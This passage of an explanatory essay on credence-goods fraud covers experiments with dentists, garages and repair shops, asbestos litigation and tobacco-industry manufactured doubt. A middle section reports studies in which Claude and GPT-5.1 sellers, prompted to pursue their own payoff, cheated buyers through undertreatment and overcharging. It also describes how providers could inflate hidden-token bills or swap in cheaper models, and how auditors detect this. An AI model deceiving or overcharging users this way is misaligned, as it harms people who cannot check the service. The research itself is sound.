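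Dulleck and colleagues compare their results with those of Huck, Lünser and Tyran, who ran essentially the same game but made every problem a big one, so that buyers always detected cheating. Reputation had a large effect in that game, and it made no difference whether buyers saw a seller's whole record or only their own dealings with her. In a version with both big and small problems, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, found significantly more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument, since low prices leave sellers little future profit to protect. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's (2020) review, *Credence goods in the literature*, publishing sellers' past behaviour did not reliably reduce fraud in that experiment either. A published record is weaker than a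 scandal, though, which also brings journalists, public anger and sometimes a regulator.

### Dentists, garages and computer shops

Students playing for a few euros may not behave like professionals with a business to protect. Researchers have therefore sent test customers to real experts with problems whose correct treatment the researchers already knew.

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one patient to 180 dentists in Switzerland. He was in his twenties, carried a recent X-ray and had a single superficial cavity. Swiss guidelines recommend brushing such a cavity and checking it again after a year, according to The Journalist's Resource. Twenty-eight percent of the dentists recommended treatment, some perhaps because they sincerely preferred to fill a cavity early. That preference would not explain why, on ordinary visits, dentists recommended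 unnecessary treatment less often when he presented himself as having higher social status. Having many competitors nearby made no significant difference, but dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to propose unnecessary work.

The economist Henry Schneider tested the effect of reputation in undercover visits to American garages, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe. The customer told some mechanics that she was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and told others that she was about to leave. More than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The prospect of a regular customer did not change what the mechanics repaired or billed for, except that they charged the newcomer about 37% less for the diagnosis. Like the sellers in the laboratory, they tried to attract her with the part of the service she could judge.

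Evidence from German garages gives more support to the idea that reputation limits overcharging. Rasch and Waibel studied undercover visits by the country's automobile association and concluded that a garage has more incentive to overcharge if it cares little about its reputation or is in financial trouble. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, Rasch and Waibel also found less fraud where more garages competed within ten kilometres.

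Online reviews could supply the public information that buyers in the laboratory lacked. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) tested this with two rounds of visits to computer repair shops. In an earlier version of the paper, Sutter and his co-authors report that customers who arrived with a correct diagnosis paid no less than others, while a wrong diagnosis more than doubled the price. Reviews were more useful. Shops with good ratings in the reviews that Yelp recommended as reliable tended to charge less, and those with bad ratings tended to charge more. But shops with favourable reviews that Yelp did not recommend also tended to charge more.

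Of these field studies, this one gives the best reason to think that public reputation can work for expert services. But it concerns prices, which customers can compare even if they never learn what was wrong with the computer.

### Can an expert market be honest without outside help?

Economic theorists disagree about whether competition can eliminate such fraud. Emons argued in 1997 that it can, because customers who cannot judge a repair may still judge the seller's incentives. Suppose a garage is fully booked, and an hour of inspecting cars pays as well as an hour of repairing them. An invented repair would then earn it nothing extra. In Emons's model, customers work out such incentives from prices, market shares and other things they can see. The model has equilibria (situations in which nobody gains by acting differently) in which every seller is honest.

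Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, reached the opposite conclusion, that their market has no equilibrium without fraud. Two garages charge the same hourly price, and a customer can refuse to pay if the car still does not work, so the only way to cheat is to prescribe too many hours. Customers differ in how much they mind waiting and in what a second opinion costs them, and the garages cannot observe either. Intuitively, if both garages were honest, a second opinion would be a waste of money, so nobody would get one. A garage with an empty afternoon could then add an hour's work with little risk. How much the garages cheat depends on the length of their queues.

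The two results are compatible because Emons assumes that all customers are alike, while Chiu and Karni assume that they differ. Chiu and Karni also leave out reputation, since their customers care about the length of a garage's queue and not about who owns it. Which model fits in practice depends on whether buyers infer sellers' incentives from prices and whether sellers post prices that keep them honest. The students did very little of either. The dentists with short waiting times behaved much like Chiu and Karni's garages with short queues.

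Chiu and Karni's argument depends on second opinions being costly, but more recent theory covers what happens as search costs fall. In *Search in Credence Goods Markets*, Liu and Moriya (2025) studied experts who differ in how well they suit a particular customer. Customers then have a reason to shop around even if they expect honesty, and an honest equilibrium can exist if search costs are low enough. *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (2026) finds that cheating and prices can both rise at first as search costs fall, and that competition forces all experts to be honest only when those costs are very low.

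A second opinion on AI advice may take only a few seconds. The tenant with the broken boiler could ask three more models, but this would help her only if they did not share the first one's fault. If they all tend to give the answer she hopes for, she will become more confident without being better informed.

### AI sellers and their stated objectives

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a single round of the game, with the same costs and values and four competing sellers. The prompt gave the model one of three objectives: to maximise its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the buyer, or to maximise their total payoff. A fourth version gave it no objective.

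When AI models played both roles, every buyer approached a seller in the markets with liability, and none did in the markets without it. The buyers' caution was reasonable, because sellers with no stated objective usually planned to cheat, and those told to maximise their own payoff always did. Telling a seller to maximise the total payoff made it honest in the markets without liability, but buyers could not see this instruction and stayed away.

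Erlei then recruited Americans online to play the same game. When no rule protected the buyers, 66% of them approached a human seller, but only 44% approached an AI seller told to maximise its own payoff. That AI undertreated and overcharged everyone. About 30% of the human sellers planned to cheat at least one of their four potential buyers. Total income was 61% of the maximum with human sellers and 37% with AI sellers. These figures count all income, so they are not on the same scale as the 0.18 and 0.84 above. Four buyers facing the AI earned a total of 3.6 points, but would have earned 6.4 by staying out. The AI's owners earned 5.2 points, compared with 3.2 for the human sellers. With liability, efficiency was 0.84 with either kind of seller.

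In the most informative part of the study, human sellers could hand their decisions over to the AI, and most did. In some markets the AI always pursued the seller's payoff, while in others the seller chose its objective. Buyers saw the prices and whether a seller was using the AI, and half of them also saw its objective. The markets shown here had no rule protecting buyers.

| AI's objective | Shown to buyers? | Efficiency | Average income per buyer | Average income per seller |
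|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the seller | Yes | 0.74 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the seller | No | 0.52 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the seller's own payoff | Yes | 0.52 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the seller's own payoff | No | 0.51 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When sellers chose the AI's objective but buyers could not see it, 53% of buyers went to a selfish AI, which charged the lowest prices but cheated them. When buyers could see the objective, only 11% chose the selfish AI, and the share who chose an AI that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Disclosure let buyers inspect the seller's objective before they bought, as they would inspect a search good. Sellers as a group earned most with a selfish AI whose objective was hidden, so they had little reason to disclose it.

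The labels in this experiment were true because Erlei controlled the prompts. The sellers also did not know that buyers might see which objective they chose, so they could not choose one to impress buyers. A company advertising its own model could label the model's objective falsely or choose an objective because it would appeal to buyers.

### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

A seller in a single-round game has no future sales to protect, so Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play 16 rounds as both buyers and sellers. In half of the markets, buyers could identify each seller and had a record of their own dealings with it. In the other half, the sellers' labels changed every round. All four sellers in a market had the same objective. The table covers markets with no rules to protect buyers and includes the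 students' figures from the matching markets with competition.

| Sellers | Undertreatment, anonymous | Undertreatment, identifiable | Efficiency, anonymous | Efficiency, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 87% | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 0.87 | 0.85 |

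Sellers that pursued their own payoff undertreated every buyer with a big problem, whether or not buyers could identify them. Sellers with no objective became somewhat more honest when they were identifiable, but still cheated most of the time. The sentence in the prompt that set the seller's objective mattered far more than reputation.

The efficiency figures need more caution than the fraud figures. If everyone trades, half of all problems are big and sellers undertreat every big one, efficiency by Erlei and Meub's measure should be about 0.32. The 0.47 and 0.50 in the table are well above that, which suggests that buyers in those markets happened to have more small problems than big ones. The mix of problems, rather than reputation, may therefore explain some of the large differences between anonymous and identifiable sellers. The students' efficiency is on a different scale, because human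 sellers also earned 1.6 points when they served nobody. Erlei and Meub conclude that reputation had no consistent effect on welfare, and their data don't support a stronger conclusion in either direction.

Making the bills verifiable did not help much. Sellers that pursued their own payoff or had no objective still undertreated 97% to 100% of big problems. Efficiency was higher when buyers could identify individual sellers (0.35 against 0.20 for the selfish sellers), but the sellers were no more honest.

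Fraud persisted because the buyers paid attention to price and little else. Hardly any of them traded at the high opening prices. Sellers then cut prices, and from the fourth round nearly every buyer traded, including those with a record of who had cheated them. Four buyers facing identifiable selfish sellers earned an average of $55 in the game's currency over the 16 rounds, and would have earned $102 by not trading. The students also favoured low prices, but less strongly. When they could choose and recognise sellers, and no rule protected them, they went to the one with the lowest price for the major treatment 64% of the time.

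The AI buyers also couldn't switch to a better seller, because all four sellers were copies of one model with the same objective. A buyer who left one cheating seller would meet another. In Erlei's earlier experiment, sellers differed and buyers could see how, and the selfish sellers lost their customers. Buyers can use reputation to select better sellers only when sellers differ and buyers can see the differences. Users of AI models may not be able to see how the models differ, even when they do.

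### How far a prompt can stand in for a disposition

In these experiments, replacing the one sentence that states the AI seller's objective cut undertreatment from 100% to 2%, with the same trained model acting as both the dishonest and the honest seller. This closely resembles a company instructing its AI sales agent to put revenue first. Customers who left such a company would be punishing it for that instruction, and the company could repair its reputation by rewriting the instruction.

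A disposition that comes from training may be harder to deal with. If nobody chose it or wrote it down, nobody can disclose it, so the remedy that worked so well in Erlei's markets is unavailable. Removing it also takes retraining, not just a new line of text.

The versions with no stated objective come closer to testing what training produced, and both models cheated by default in them. But the prompt still told the model to "pretend" to be a participant, stay in character and find a strategy, and it called the two sides Player A and Player B. A model might treat undertreatment in such a setting as a legal move, like a bluff in poker, and still give honest advice to someone with a broken boiler.

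Erlei partly addressed this objection. In the markets with human buyers, he told Claude that it was playing for a real person and that its choices would affect other people's earnings. It still cheated, and in one version it undertreated buyers at prices where this earned it nothing extra. However, he had also told it to care only about the seller's payoff, so the result is better evidence of how the model follows a selfish instruction than of what it would do without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 are no longer current models, and newer ones may play differently.

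### Hidden quality in AI services

The experimenters made it possible for the sellers in these games to cheat. Separate research shows that real AI services also have qualities their users cannot check.

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, asked 1,263 people to make a series of estimates with advice from an algorithm whose quality they could not verify. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped participants recognise that it was biased, but they then made worse decisions. They made better decisions when they saw the correct answer after every round. In effect, that feedback turned a credence good into an experience good, as seeing the day's weather does for a forecast, but the tenant with the boiler will never get such feedback.

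Users may not be able to check the bill either. Many AI models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word) for both the reasoning and the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that most major providers show at most a summary of the reasoning. In its example, a customer pays for 2,624 tokens of reasoning that she cannot read, about eight times as many as in the answer.

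*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways a provider could exploit this. The provider could overcharge by billing for tokens the model never produced. Or it could overtreat by secretly adding an instruction such as "think as many steps as you can", so that the model produces extra reasoning without improving the answer. Publishing the full reasoning would not rule out overtreatment, because every token on the bill would be genuine, and someone would still have to judge whether the question needed that much reasoning.

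A provider could also undertreat its customers by answering with a cheaper model than the one they are paying for. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways of detecting this from outside. Detection is difficult, they explain, because the customer sees only the text that comes back, and a dishonest provider can switch models at random, use a compressed copy of the promised model, or recognise a well-known test and use the promised model to answer it. One remedy they discuss is special hardware that could prove which model is running, if providers agreed to install it.

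If a provider substitutes a cheaper model only some of the time, no single answer reveals the substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method that looks for a pattern across many answers, while allowing for differences in how honest providers run the same model. Its tests used 143,955 responses. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it wrongly flagged honest services no more than 7% of the time.

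These papers show that such cheating is possible and hard to see, but not that any large provider does it. They also suggest that an auditor would have to expose it by sending enough requests to a named service to build a case, because a customer can't prove cheating from one disappointing answer. Customers would have good reason to leave after a credible exposure, since they are the ones being cheated.

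## Asbestos: harm that appeared decades after the sale

American use of asbestos peaked at 803,000 tons in 1973, almost half a century after doctors began to report the disease it causes. By 2025 it had fallen to about 50 tons. The dates show how long it took to trace the harm, and whether customers left before courts and regulators acted.

### How the fibres cause disease

Clarence Borel became an insulation worker in 1936 and spent the next 33 years, mostly in Texas, fitting materials that contained asbestos. Judge Wisdom (1973), in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, recounts what happened to him. Borel blew dust out of his nostrils by the handful at the end of a working day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but the insulators told each other that it "dissolves as it hits your lungs". In 1964, a doctor examining him for an insurance policy saw that his lung X-rays were cloudy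 and advised him to avoid the dust. Doctors diagnosed asbestosis in January 1969. A year later they removed his right lung and found that he also had mesothelioma. He died before his case came to trial.

Asbestos is a group of minerals that form fine, strong fibres. People who cut or handle it breathe some of them in, and fibres that lodge deep in the lungs can stay there for life. Immune cells cannot break them down, and the resulting inflammation slowly turns elastic lung tissue into scar tissue, a condition called asbestosis. Wisdom notes that it generally takes ten to twenty-five years or more to show. It can progress for decades after exposure ends.

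Mesothelioma is a nearly always fatal cancer of the membranes around the lungs and abdominal organs. It often appears 30 or 40 years after the first exposure to asbestos. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Current Issues in Asbestos Litigation* (2006) gives average delays of 10 to 50 years for the various asbestos diseases.

Builders, shipyards and factories chose asbestos because it was cheap, did not burn, kept heat in pipes and boilers, and strengthened cement, floor tiles and brakes. Virta (2006) reports in *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* that asbestos had about 3,000 uses by 1958. He adds that without many of these products, health and safety might have suffered in other ways, such as from fires.

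A contractor who bought pipe insulation in 1940 therefore had little to complain about in 1970. The men who fitted it were harmed, and this was mostly a third-party harm because they had not bought the insulation. Unlike people who live downwind of a polluting mill, though, workers can ask for higher pay or change trades if they know about the danger. Borel testified that he would have left the trade if he had known how dangerous the dust was.

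### What doctors and manufacturers knew

In 1924, an English doctor named Cooke described asbestosis in someone who had woven asbestos textiles for twenty years. Medical journals reported many similar cases over the next decade, including some among American insulation workers by 1934. According to Wisdom, doctors universally accepted the danger of asbestosis by the mid-1930s. In 1938, the US Public Health Service documented the risk in textile factories and urged precautions.

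Manufacturers were following this research. In October 1935, Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at its larger rival Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that asbestosis should get as little publicity as possible. The letters became widely known only in the late 1970s, after lawyers for sick workers obtained them.

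The correspondence is good evidence that Johns-Manville and Raybestos-Manhattan knew about asbestosis and preferred silence, but not that they knew about mesothelioma, which researchers firmly linked to asbestos much later. It also shows one way competition can fail to prevent this kind of harm. A paint firm can gain by telling customers that a rival's paint peels, but a warning about Johns-Manville's asbestos would have frightened Raybestos-Manhattan's customers too.

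In 1945, the first large survey of American insulation workers found only three cases of asbestosis among men in eastern navy shipyards. The researchers called the covering of pipes with asbestos "a relatively safe operation", but 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, so most could not yet have had a disease that doctors could detect. The researchers themselves warned that the results might have been much worse among men who had worked for years in heavy dust.

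Better evidence came from studies that looked further back. In 1960, doctors in South Africa described 33 cases of mesothelioma, nearly all in people who had worked with asbestos or lived near the mines. In 1964, the American physician Irving Selikoff and his colleagues published a study of 632 insulation workers in New York and New Jersey who had entered the trade before 1943. They used union records to follow the men through 1962. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with about seven expected from ordinary death rates. Neither an insulation worker nor his employer's customers could have made that comparison from their own experience.

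### Whether buyers reacted before the courts

The table lists these events alongside American asbestos consumption. The figures up to 2002 come from the US Geological Survey's *Asbestos Statistics* (2008), and the last figure comes from its latest annual summary, *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026).

| Year | Event | US consumption (metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | Cooke reports a case of asbestosis | 165,000 |
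| 1935 | Simpson and Brown exchange letters | 158,000 |
| 1945 | Survey of navy shipyards | 343,000 |
| 1964 | Selikoff's study of insulation workers | 738,000 |
| 1972 | Federal limit on asbestos dust at work | 747,000 |
| 1973 | Borel wins his appeal | 803,000 |
| 1975 | | 551,000 |
| 1979 | | 561,000 |
| 1982 | Johns-Manville files for bankruptcy | 247,000 |
| 1989 | Federal government bans most uses | 55,300 |
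| 1991 | A court overturns the ban | 34,800 |
| 2002 | The last American asbestos mine closes | 6,850 |
| 2025 | | 50 |

Buyers as a group did not react first. American asbestos consumption peaked in 1973, after the first federal limits on dust and in the same year as the Borel decision, at 9% above its level in the year of Selikoff's study. Americans used about 6.5 million tons from 1965 to 1973, roughly a fifth of everything they used between 1900 and 2003. Some customers may have left during those years while a growing economy brought in others, which the totals would hide, but any such losses were too small to prevent the peak.

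The fall after 1973 had several causes. Consumption dropped by 28% in 1975, when the economy was in recession and a mill fire, a landslide in a major mine and strikes disrupted supplies from Canada, the source of most American asbestos. Consumption rose by about 20% in 1976. The steepest lasting decline was between 1979 and 1982, when consumption fell by 56%. Another recession probably contributed, but this time consumption did not recover.

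By 1989, when the government banned most uses, consumption had already fallen by 93%. It kept falling after a court overturned the ban. Buyers and manufacturers therefore gave up most asbestos without a general ban, which is the best evidence in this history that markets can remove a product with a hidden harm. Virta attributes the decline to public opposition and lawsuits, which pushed manufacturers towards substitutes such as fibreglass shingles and plastic pipes.

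The effects of bad publicity and lawsuits are hard to separate, but a comparison with other countries suggests that bad publicity alone would have reduced asbestos use less. From 1973 to 1985, American consumption fell by 80%, while world production rose by about 1%. Buyers abroad could learn of the same medical research, but most of their suppliers did not face American juries. The comparison is rough because the Soviet Union, which became the largest user, had no free market, and poorer countries needed cheap pipes and roofing more. Several countries in western Europe also cut their use.

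Substitutes also mattered, because even a well-informed buyer cannot punish a product by switching if nothing else does the job. The amount of asbestos in American flooring fell from 198,000 tons in 1973 to 7,000 in 1985, but the amount in brakes, clutches and similar products only halved, from 72,000 to 34,000. Alternatives for brakes were probably harder to find. According to Virta, researchers had been looking for substitutes since the Second World War, for strategic rather than health reasons, and it took about twenty years for any to make inroads into the market.

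### Tracing the disease to the substance and the maker

Mesothelioma is a signature disease of asbestos, meaning that it is so rare without asbestos exposure that each case points to that cause. A doctor who sees several cases in one shipyard town has a strong clue that asbestos is responsible, whereas several cases of a more common cancer might be due to chance or tobacco.

Mesothelioma is linked to asbestos so closely that researchers use it to measure exposure. *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023* (Girardi, Brauer and colleagues, 2026) compares a country's excess of mesothelioma deaths with the excess in a heavily exposed population. Suppose mesothelioma kills 1 in a million unexposed people each year, 101 in a million in a heavily exposed workforce, and 11 in a million in the country as a whole. The country's excess is 10 per million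 and the workforce's is 100, so the method treats a tenth of the country's population as heavily exposed.

That estimate then helps with diseases that have many causes. Asbestos kills more people through lung cancer than through mesothelioma, but tobacco also causes lung cancer. If a group of asbestos workers has twice the lung cancer rate of comparable people, asbestos accounts for half of the group's cases, but doctors often cannot tell which ones. Mesothelioma cases therefore exposed a danger that also killed many people whose own illnesses could not be traced to asbestos.

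Identifying the firm responsible was harder, because Borel had worked at many sites with products from many makers, and each exposure could add to the damage. Judge Wisdom concluded that it was impossible in practice to determine which exposure had caused his disease. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, a typical claimant sues 60 or more companies for this reason. Workers' compensation laws generally prevent employees from suing their own employers, so they sued the makers.

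Courts normally require an injured person to prove that a particular defendant caused the injury. If they had applied this rule strictly, each maker could have blamed the others and none would have paid. The Borel court reasoned instead that because asbestos damage accumulates, a jury could find that every maker whose products the worker had regularly handled had caused some of it. If the makers could not show how to divide the harm, each was liable for all of it.

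The court also refused to excuse asbestos makers for not knowing the danger. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), the makers were liable because they had neither tested their products for harmful effects nor used scientific knowledge that had been public for over 30 years. Under this rule, a firm can't escape liability by choosing not to investigate.

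Later courts disagreed about how much contact with a product a worker had to prove. In *Lohrmann v. Pittsburgh Corning* (1986), a federal appeals court required evidence that the worker had regularly worked near the product over an extended period. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), California's supreme court let a worker win by showing that a product had contributed substantially to his risk of cancer, without proving that its fibres had started the tumour.

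Courts could also divide the damages by each firm's share of sales, even without proof that the worker had been exposed to that firm's product. California had allowed this in 1980 for DES, a drug that many companies made to the same formula. Most courts rejected it for asbestos, because asbestos products differ in how much asbestos they contain and how easily they release dust.

### What the lawsuits cost and who received the money

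These rules made it possible for sick workers to win, but the system they created was expensive. Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005), in *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, a summary of research at the RAND Corporation, estimate that about 730,000 people had filed claims in the United States by the end of 2002. Businesses and insurers had spent more than $70 billion on them. For each dollar spent:

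- Claimants received 42 cents.
- Defence costs took 31 cents.
- Claimants' lawyers and related costs took 27 cents.

The claimants' share comes to about $29 billion, an average of $40,000 each, though their injuries varied widely. By the early 2000s, about 90% of new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and some evidence suggests that most of those claimants could still carry out daily activities normally.

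Some claimants probably had no asbestos disease. The American Academy of Actuaries cites a 2004 study in which independent radiologists reviewed about 500 X-rays from asbestos lawsuits. Doctors hired by claimants' lawyers had found signs of disease in 96% of them; the independent radiologists found abnormalities in 4.5%. Those X-rays may not be typical of all claims, but such a large difference suggests that many claims in mass lawsuits were weak. Spending on weak claims left less money for people who fell ill later.

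Johns-Manville, the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. A trust for its victims began to pay claims only in 1988, more than five years later, and few people with mesothelioma live that long after diagnosis. The trust at first paid claims in full but soon ran short of money. By 2006 it was paying 5% of a claim's agreed value, so a person with a claim valued at $12,000 received $600.

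The long delay before the disease appears made this especially unfair. A shipyard worker who fell ill in 1980 could seek full damages from Johns-Manville, while a coworker who had breathed the same dust but fell ill in 2005 could get only a twentieth of his claim's value from the trust. Many others were in the coworker's position. By the end of 2004, the trust had received about 647,000 claims, and its forecasters expected about 850,000 more.

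By the middle of 2004, at least 73 companies facing many asbestos claims had filed for bankruptcy. As companies went bankrupt, claimants demanded more from the remaining firms, including some with only a minor connection to asbestos, and insurers excluded asbestos from new policies. By the end of 2002, people had sued at least 8,400 companies and other organisations, in nearly every American industry.

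Carroll and colleagues argue that this weakens deterrence, because managers have no reason to be more careful if they think lawsuits have little to do with their own conduct. The original makers, by contrast, were hard to deter because the harm appeared so late. The threat of damages can discourage a harm that takes thirty years to appear, even when the threat of losing every customer by then would deter little, but only if the firm expects to still exist to pay. Anyone who ran Johns-Manville in 1935 was likely to have retired long before 1982, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime kept their profits.

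### The law and the number of deaths today

In March 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American firms still imported or used. The EPA's *Risk Management for Asbestos, Part 1* says the ban on imports for chlorine production took effect immediately, but some other deadlines are years away. Eight chlorine plants still used asbestos when the EPA issued the rule. Six have to stop within five years, and Flanagan gives 2036 as the deadline for the last. A government site that disposes of nuclear materials may use asbestos gaskets through 2037.

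On 19 November 2026, a federal appeals court dismissed every challenge to the ban. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning an injury that entitled them to bring the case. The court did not decide whether the ban was lawful. The ban therefore remains in force, unlike the broader 1989 ban, which the same court overturned.

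One of the groups that wanted a stricter rule included firefighters. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that they cited evidence that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the rate of the general population, but the court considered their claim of increased risk too speculative to count as an injury. Because mesothelioma develops so slowly, someone who waits until an injury is certain may wait for decades.

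The rule also does not cover the asbestos already in buildings, which can endanger people who repair or demolish those buildings. Many other countries still install asbestos. Flanagan estimates that the world used 930,000 tons in 2025, more than the United States used in its peak year.

Girardi and colleagues report about 231,000 deaths worldwide in 2023 from cancers caused by asbestos at work. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Asbestos* (2024) gives a similar figure of more than 200,000 a year, based on estimates for 2016. The death rate in the United States and Canada has fallen by about 2% a year since 1990, but in 2023, fifty years after US consumption peaked, it was still the highest in the Americas at 5.1 per 100,000 people.

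## Cigarettes: known harm, organised doubt and a misleading test

Unlike most of the people asbestos killed, smokers buy the product that harms them. They choose among competing brands every week and bear most of the risk, although their smoke also harms people around them. Cigarette makers should therefore have had much more to fear from losing customers than Johns-Manville did, at least once smokers knew of the danger. In 1950, medical journals published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but American cigarette consumption per adult kept rising, with interruptions, until 1963.

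### How researchers found the harm

In England and Wales, lung cancer killed 612 people in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Some experts thought that doctors had merely become better at recognising it, while others suspected car exhaust or the tar on new roads. Doctors could not learn much about the cause from their own patients, because nearly all the men they treated smoked, whether or not they had lung cancer.

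*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients who had diseases other than cancer. Doll and Hill matched each cancer patient with someone of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital. Interviewers asked everyone about their smoking. The table gives the results for men.

| | Men with lung cancer | Men with other diseases |
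|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 647 | 622 |
| Non-smokers | 2 | 27 |

There were about 324 smokers for every non-smoker among the men with lung cancer, and 23 among the other men. Dividing 324 by 23 gives about 14, and because lung cancer is rare, this means smokers were about 14 times as likely as non-smokers to get the disease. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) gives the same figure. The estimate is imprecise because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers. But the smokers with lung cancer were also about twice as likely as the other smokers to smoke 25 or more cigarettes a day.

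The interviewers usually knew who had lung cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill checked for this by looking at 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. Those patients reported smoking no more than the other patients without the disease.

In the United States, Ernest Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a surgeon, had published a similar study a few months earlier. Only 1.3% of their 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of men in hospital for other reasons. Doll and Hill next surveyed about 40,000 British doctors on how much they smoked, then tracked their deaths. Over the first four and a half years, lung cancer killed 7 in 100,000 non-smoking men a year, and 166 in 100,000 of those who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. This design removed the worry that sick people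 might misremember or exaggerate their smoking.

Many doctors resisted the conclusion, and Thun suggests this was because most of them smoked. Graham had been a heavy smoker himself until he gave up in 1951, and he died of lung cancer in 1957.

### How the industry manufactured doubt

The popular press took up the subject in 1953. By then, Wynder and Graham had painted tobacco tar on the skin of mice and produced tumours in about half of them. In TIME's *Beyond Any Doubt*, Graham said the experiments proved that cigarette smoke contained something that could cause cancer.

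The cigarette companies replied in January with TIRC's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They founded TIRC, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, at the same time to pay for research on smoking and health. They told smokers there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". SourceWatch's *The Frank Statement original draft* reproduces an earlier version, in which the companies also promised never to sell a product "shown to be the cause of any serious human ailment", but the published advertisement left this promise out.

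*The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of evidence to promote an agenda. Doubt could keep people smoking even if the companies never convinced them that cigarettes were safe, because smokers who thought that scientists were still arguing had a reason to wait for the answer before quitting. In 1972, Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the industry's lobbying group, described its strategy over the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

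The research programme helped to keep the question open. In 1960, the scientist who chaired its advisory board testified that the programme had sponsored no studies of tobacco smoke. In a 1989 survey of the scientists it was funding, only one in six thought their work had anything to do with the effects of smoking on health.

Companies also produced misleading evidence of their own. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes two studies in which the American Tobacco Company compared its workers, many of them heavy smokers, with the general population and found no extra deaths. The comparison was biased because workers are healthier on average than the general population, which includes people too ill to work. By 1964, seven studies that followed smokers and non-smokers over time had found that smokers were about 11 times as likely to die of lung cancer.

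Internal documents show that company scientists took the evidence seriously from the start. In 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at RJ Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, a scientist from British American Tobacco visited leading researchers inside and outside the North American industry and reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1962, another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, wrote that the company had left much of its data on smoke unpublished because it concerned substances that cause or promote cancer, or material the company might patent.

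A chemist's belief in 1953 does not prove what the directors believed. An industry lawyer later recalled that many officials at the time expected the charges to turn out false. This excuse is much weaker for later years, and the companies were still disputing the link in the 1990s.

The US government sued the main cigarette companies for fraud in 1999. In *Final Opinion* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had known for decades that smoking caused disease while denying it in public. She also found that they had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to keep people addicted, and had promoted "light" cigarettes as less harmful although they knew they were not. An appeals court upheld her finding that all the companies were liable, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009).

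Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that the companies faced only minor sanctions, because an earlier appeal had limited what Kessler could impose. She did order them to publish corrections. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* notes that these first appeared on prime-time television and in major newspapers in November 2017, which was almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

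### What happened to cigarette sales

The table gives American consumption per adult, from CDC's *Consumption Data*.

| Year | Event | Cigarettes per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | First strong studies | 3,552 |
| 1952 | | 3,886 |
| 1954 | Frank Statement | 3,546 |
| 1958 | | 3,953 |
| 1963 | | 4,345 |
| 1964 | Surgeon General's report | 4,194 |
| 1970 | | 3,985 |
| 1973 | | 4,148 |
| 1998 | Settlement with the states | 2,275 |
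| 1999 | | 2,101 |
| 2004 | | 1,814 |

Publication in medical journals had no visible effect on cigarette consumption, which rose by 9% over the next two years. Press coverage had a much larger effect. Consumption fell by 9% between 1952 and 1954, though a recession may have contributed, but by 1958 it had passed its earlier level.

In January 1964, the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report linking smoking to lung cancer. Consumption fell by 3.5% that year. It partly recovered but never returned to its 1963 peak.

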